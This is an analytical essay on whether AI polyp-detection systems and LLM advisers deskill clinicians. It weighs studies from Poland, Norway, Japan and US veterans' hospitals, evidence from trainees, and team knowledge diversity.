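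In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for marking suspected polyps. From then on, the system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same 19 endoscopists, who averaged nearly 28 years' experience, worked both with and without it.

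In the three months before endoscopists began using AI, they found an adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 percent). In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The fall of 6.0 percentage points was statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained so after adjusting for patients' age and sex. At the old rate, the endoscopists would have found an adenoma or cancer in about 39 more of the 648 patients. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed.

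The study was observational and had no comparison centers without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were tired or hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took, which would have helped to test this.

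The two centers with the highest rates before AI also had the biggest drops. Chance could produce this pattern if those centers had an unusually good autumn.

A loss of unaided skill alone also does not easily explain the detection rate on days with AI. That rate was 25.3 percent, lower than the same endoscopists had achieved before they had any AI, even though such systems raised detection by about eight points in a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials. The endoscopists may have become less thorough whether the AI was on or off, or the patients or the schedule may have changed in a way that lowered detection on both kinds of day.

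Osmani also doubted that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits. An endoscopist used to seeing a box around each polyp may search less actively when no boxes appear. Budzyń and colleagues cited an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI. A hospital should be able to correct a habit more quickly than it could restore a lost skill.

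### Later tests in Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so the Norwegian and Polish percentages measure somewhat different things.

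| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced endoscopists | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's detection rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95 percent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end of that interval corresponds to a detection rate of about 23 percent, so a loss of five percentage points is still possible. Chance could also explain much of the disagreement between the Polish and Norwegian results, since their odds ratios (0.69 and 0.93) differ by less than twice the standard error of the difference (*z* ≈ 1.8).

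Another possible explanation, from Pedersen and colleagues, is that the harm may disappear once endoscopists stop using AI. The Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. This would suggest that the harm came from habit rather than lost skill. The Norwegian measure would also have missed a decline limited to the smallest polyps.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a center in Japan that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Over three years, it compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Unaided detection did not decline. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that, among the 53 endoscopists, those who had detected more adenomas before AI kept improving without it, while the others did not change significantly.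 Improvement from three years of practice may have hidden a modest loss of skill.

Henry and East, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), noticed that endoscopists in the Japanese study found more cancers and high-grade adenomas without AI than with it. They suggested that the AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* gives the counts as 31 cancers and 79 high-grade adenomas without AI, and 16 and 72 with it. The two groups had equal numbers of patients, so the difference in adenomas is negligible. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, but the cancers averaged about 2 centimeters across and would have been easy to see without AI. Okumura therefore thought it more likely that the groups differed in some way the matching did not account for.

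*Augmentation or erosion?* classed the loss of unaided skill as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect, and considered only the Polish study on this question. The Norwegian and Japanese results make a lasting loss look less likely. They are less informative about endoscopists who alternate between working with and without AI, which is how many hospitals will use it.

### Skill never acquired

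Trainees have no earlier skill to return to if the AI fails. The most direct evidence comes from a Chinese trial of AI tutors, reported in a 2026 preprint by Fan and colleagues and described by Bihorac. When students were tested without AI a week later, 24.6 percent of those who had started with an AI that questioned them solved the hard case, compared with 14.4 percent of those who could ask the AI for answers and 9 percent of those who had no AI.

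Students who got answers from an AI did slightly better than students who had no AI, though the difference could easily be chance. If the 389 students in the analysis were split evenly among the three groups, the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference would run from about −2 to 13 points. The interval for the advantage of an AI that asked questions over one that gave answers would run from about 1 to 20 points. The trial therefore offers some evidence that students learn more when an AI asks them questions than when it gives them answers, but no evidence that getting answers from an AI is worse for learning than having no AI.

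Even the first result is uncertain, because it rests on a single case and the analysis left out 107 of the 496 randomized students. If students who found the questioning tool frustrating were more likely to drop out, the tool would look better than it was.

Evidence from colonoscopy does not show AI holding trainees back either. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the independent work of six endoscopists and found better quality measures among those who had trained with AI. In a group that small, one or two talented trainees could produce that result. In Norway, the less experienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had AI, but after adjustment for differences between the endoscopists, almost none of the gain remained once the AI was removed (odds ratio 1.03). Three of the seven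 did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period, so the study could have missed a modest lasting effect in either direction.

Colonoscopy may be an unusually favorable case. The AI draws a box around a polyp, and the trainee sees at once what a polyp looks like. An LLM that names a diagnosis may leave a student without practice in the steps that lead to it, such as deciding which symptoms matter.

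The risk extends beyond students because, as *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out, a clinician with long general experience can still be a novice with a particular kind of patient. A cardiologist who asks an AI about a rash has never learned much dermatology and may never need to if good answers are always available. In a transactive memory system, that division of labor is acceptable as long as there is still a dermatologist to ask.

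### Knowledge that becomes the same

A team gains from having several members only if they know different things or make different mistakes. In 2021, Fügener and colleagues used experiments and simulations outside medicine to study how giving everyone advice from the same AI affects these differences. According to Meske and colleagues' summary, the advice made individuals more accurate but reduced their unique knowledge, meaning what they know that the AI does not. Smaller groups benefited from the AI, but larger ones could do worse with it than without it.

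A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose a group of clinicians decides yes-or-no questions by majority vote. Each clinician is right 75 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They then get an AI that is right 85 percent of the time. Each clinician adopts its answer in 70 percent of cases and otherwise relies on their own judgment.

| Number of clinicians voting | Group right without AI | Group right with AI |
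|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 82% |
| 3 | 84% | 86% |
| 5 | 90% | 86% |
| 9 | 95% | 85% |

Adding people to a group without AI helps because the others usually outvote one person's error. When the group uses AI, most members make the same mistake whenever the AI does, so adding people hardly helps. Real clinicians share training and blind spots, so large groups without AI would be less accurate than in the table. Hospital teams also seldom vote. The closest real setting to the example is a tumor board, whose members might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation if they had all consulted the same chatbot beforehand.

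A team can also lose the benefit of its members' different knowledge if they stop talking to one another. In their survey of software professionals, Annunziata and colleagues explained that team members stay up to date on who knows what by repeatedly consulting one another. If developers ask an AI instead, they might gradually lose track of what their colleagues know.

The survey found the opposite association. Developers who made more considered use of AI for specialized work consulted colleagues more, and those who consulted more reported less fragmented knowledge in their teams. For coordinating work, AI use was associated with better communication but not with how often people interacted. This was a single survey in which everyone already used AI, so sociable developers may just be more thoughtful about their tools. Meske and colleagues' interviewees, who also worked outside medicine,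 often asked the AI before asking a person. Neither study measured consultation before and after a team adopted AI. Hospitals could do that with data they already have, such as the number of calls to pharmacists and specialists.

### Which skills can clinicians afford to lose?

Patients are not always worse off when clinicians lose a skill. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study it discusses, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued for thinking in terms of "skill reallocation." Once a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practice that part less and can attend to something else. An endoscopist who no longer scans every frame for polyps might take more care to expose the whole lining of the bowel. They compared this to the use of calculators and autopilots.

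Experiments on memory offer some support for the idea that offloading one task frees mental effort for others. Storm and Stone found that people who saved one file were better at learning the material that came next, presumably because they no longer had to hold the first in mind. But van de Sande and colleagues went too far in saying that the Polish study shows this reallocation already happening, because Budzyń's team recorded a fall in detection and no improvement in anything else. Autopilots are also a mixed precedent. In a reply to the letters, the Polish researchers noted that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. They also said that their study was meant to suggest hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

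A better argument for accepting some loss of skill is that AI may improve detection by more than the loss reduces it. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports a study that randomly gave polyp-marking AI to some American veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the 42 hospitals that received it and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the 97 that did not, a gain of 4.9 points relative to the comparison hospitals. Budzyń and colleagues had suspected that AI seems effective in trials partly because doctors in the comparison group have lost skill by using it on other patients. Such a loss cannot explain this gain, because the comparison hospitals did not have the device.

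Suppose AI adds 4.9 points to detection when it is on, and unaided detection falls by 6 points, as it did in Poland. Patients as a group are then better off if AI is on in more than about 55 percent of colonoscopies (6 ÷ 10.9). This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different countries and the second may not reflect lost skill at all. It does suggest that a hospital with AI in one room out of four has more reason to worry than one with AI in every room.

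The average also doesn't show which skills are lost. Clinicians can safely lose a skill if its absence would become obvious before a patient was harmed and someone else could then supply it. Calculating a standard risk score by hand is one such skill, because a missing score is easy to notice and a colleague can look up the formula.

When endoscopists miss a polyp that the AI has not marked either, nothing alerts them, and often nobody else is looking. The software in the veterans' hospitals did not improve detection of sessile serrated lesions, another kind of precancerous growth, so endoscopists there still have to find these largely by themselves. They also have to move the camera well, because software cannot mark a polyp hidden behind a fold.

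To check a diagnosis from an LLM, a physician needs to be able to examine the patient and take a history, because the model has only the information someone gives it. The physician also needs to know which findings would count against the diagnosis and recognize when a patient is unlike those the tool handles well. Remembering every rare cause of muscle weakness matters less, because the physician can easily find a list and test each entry against the patient.

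Most members of a team can let some skills lapse if a few keep them up and the others know who those few are. If half of a department's physicians can still do a task unaided and four randomly chosen physicians are on duty, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one of them can do it. If only a quarter can, the chance is 68 percent. Relying on a colleague works for tasks that can wait, such as reading an unusual scan, but not for a decision in the middle of a procedure.

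Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off, either in simulation or in routine work, to preserve the skills that everyone needs. Routine work is more realistic, but patients go without the AI's help. If the AI raises adenoma detection by 4.9 percentage points, switching it off for 20 colonoscopies means that about one patient leaves with an adenoma that the endoscopist would otherwise have found.

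They also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before the AI arrived and the same number from afterwards. Each of the Polish centers did about 200 in the three months before AI. At that pace, a center working alone would need about a year of records from before the AI and another year's worth of unaided colonoscopies after it. Most centers would therefore do better to pool their figures.
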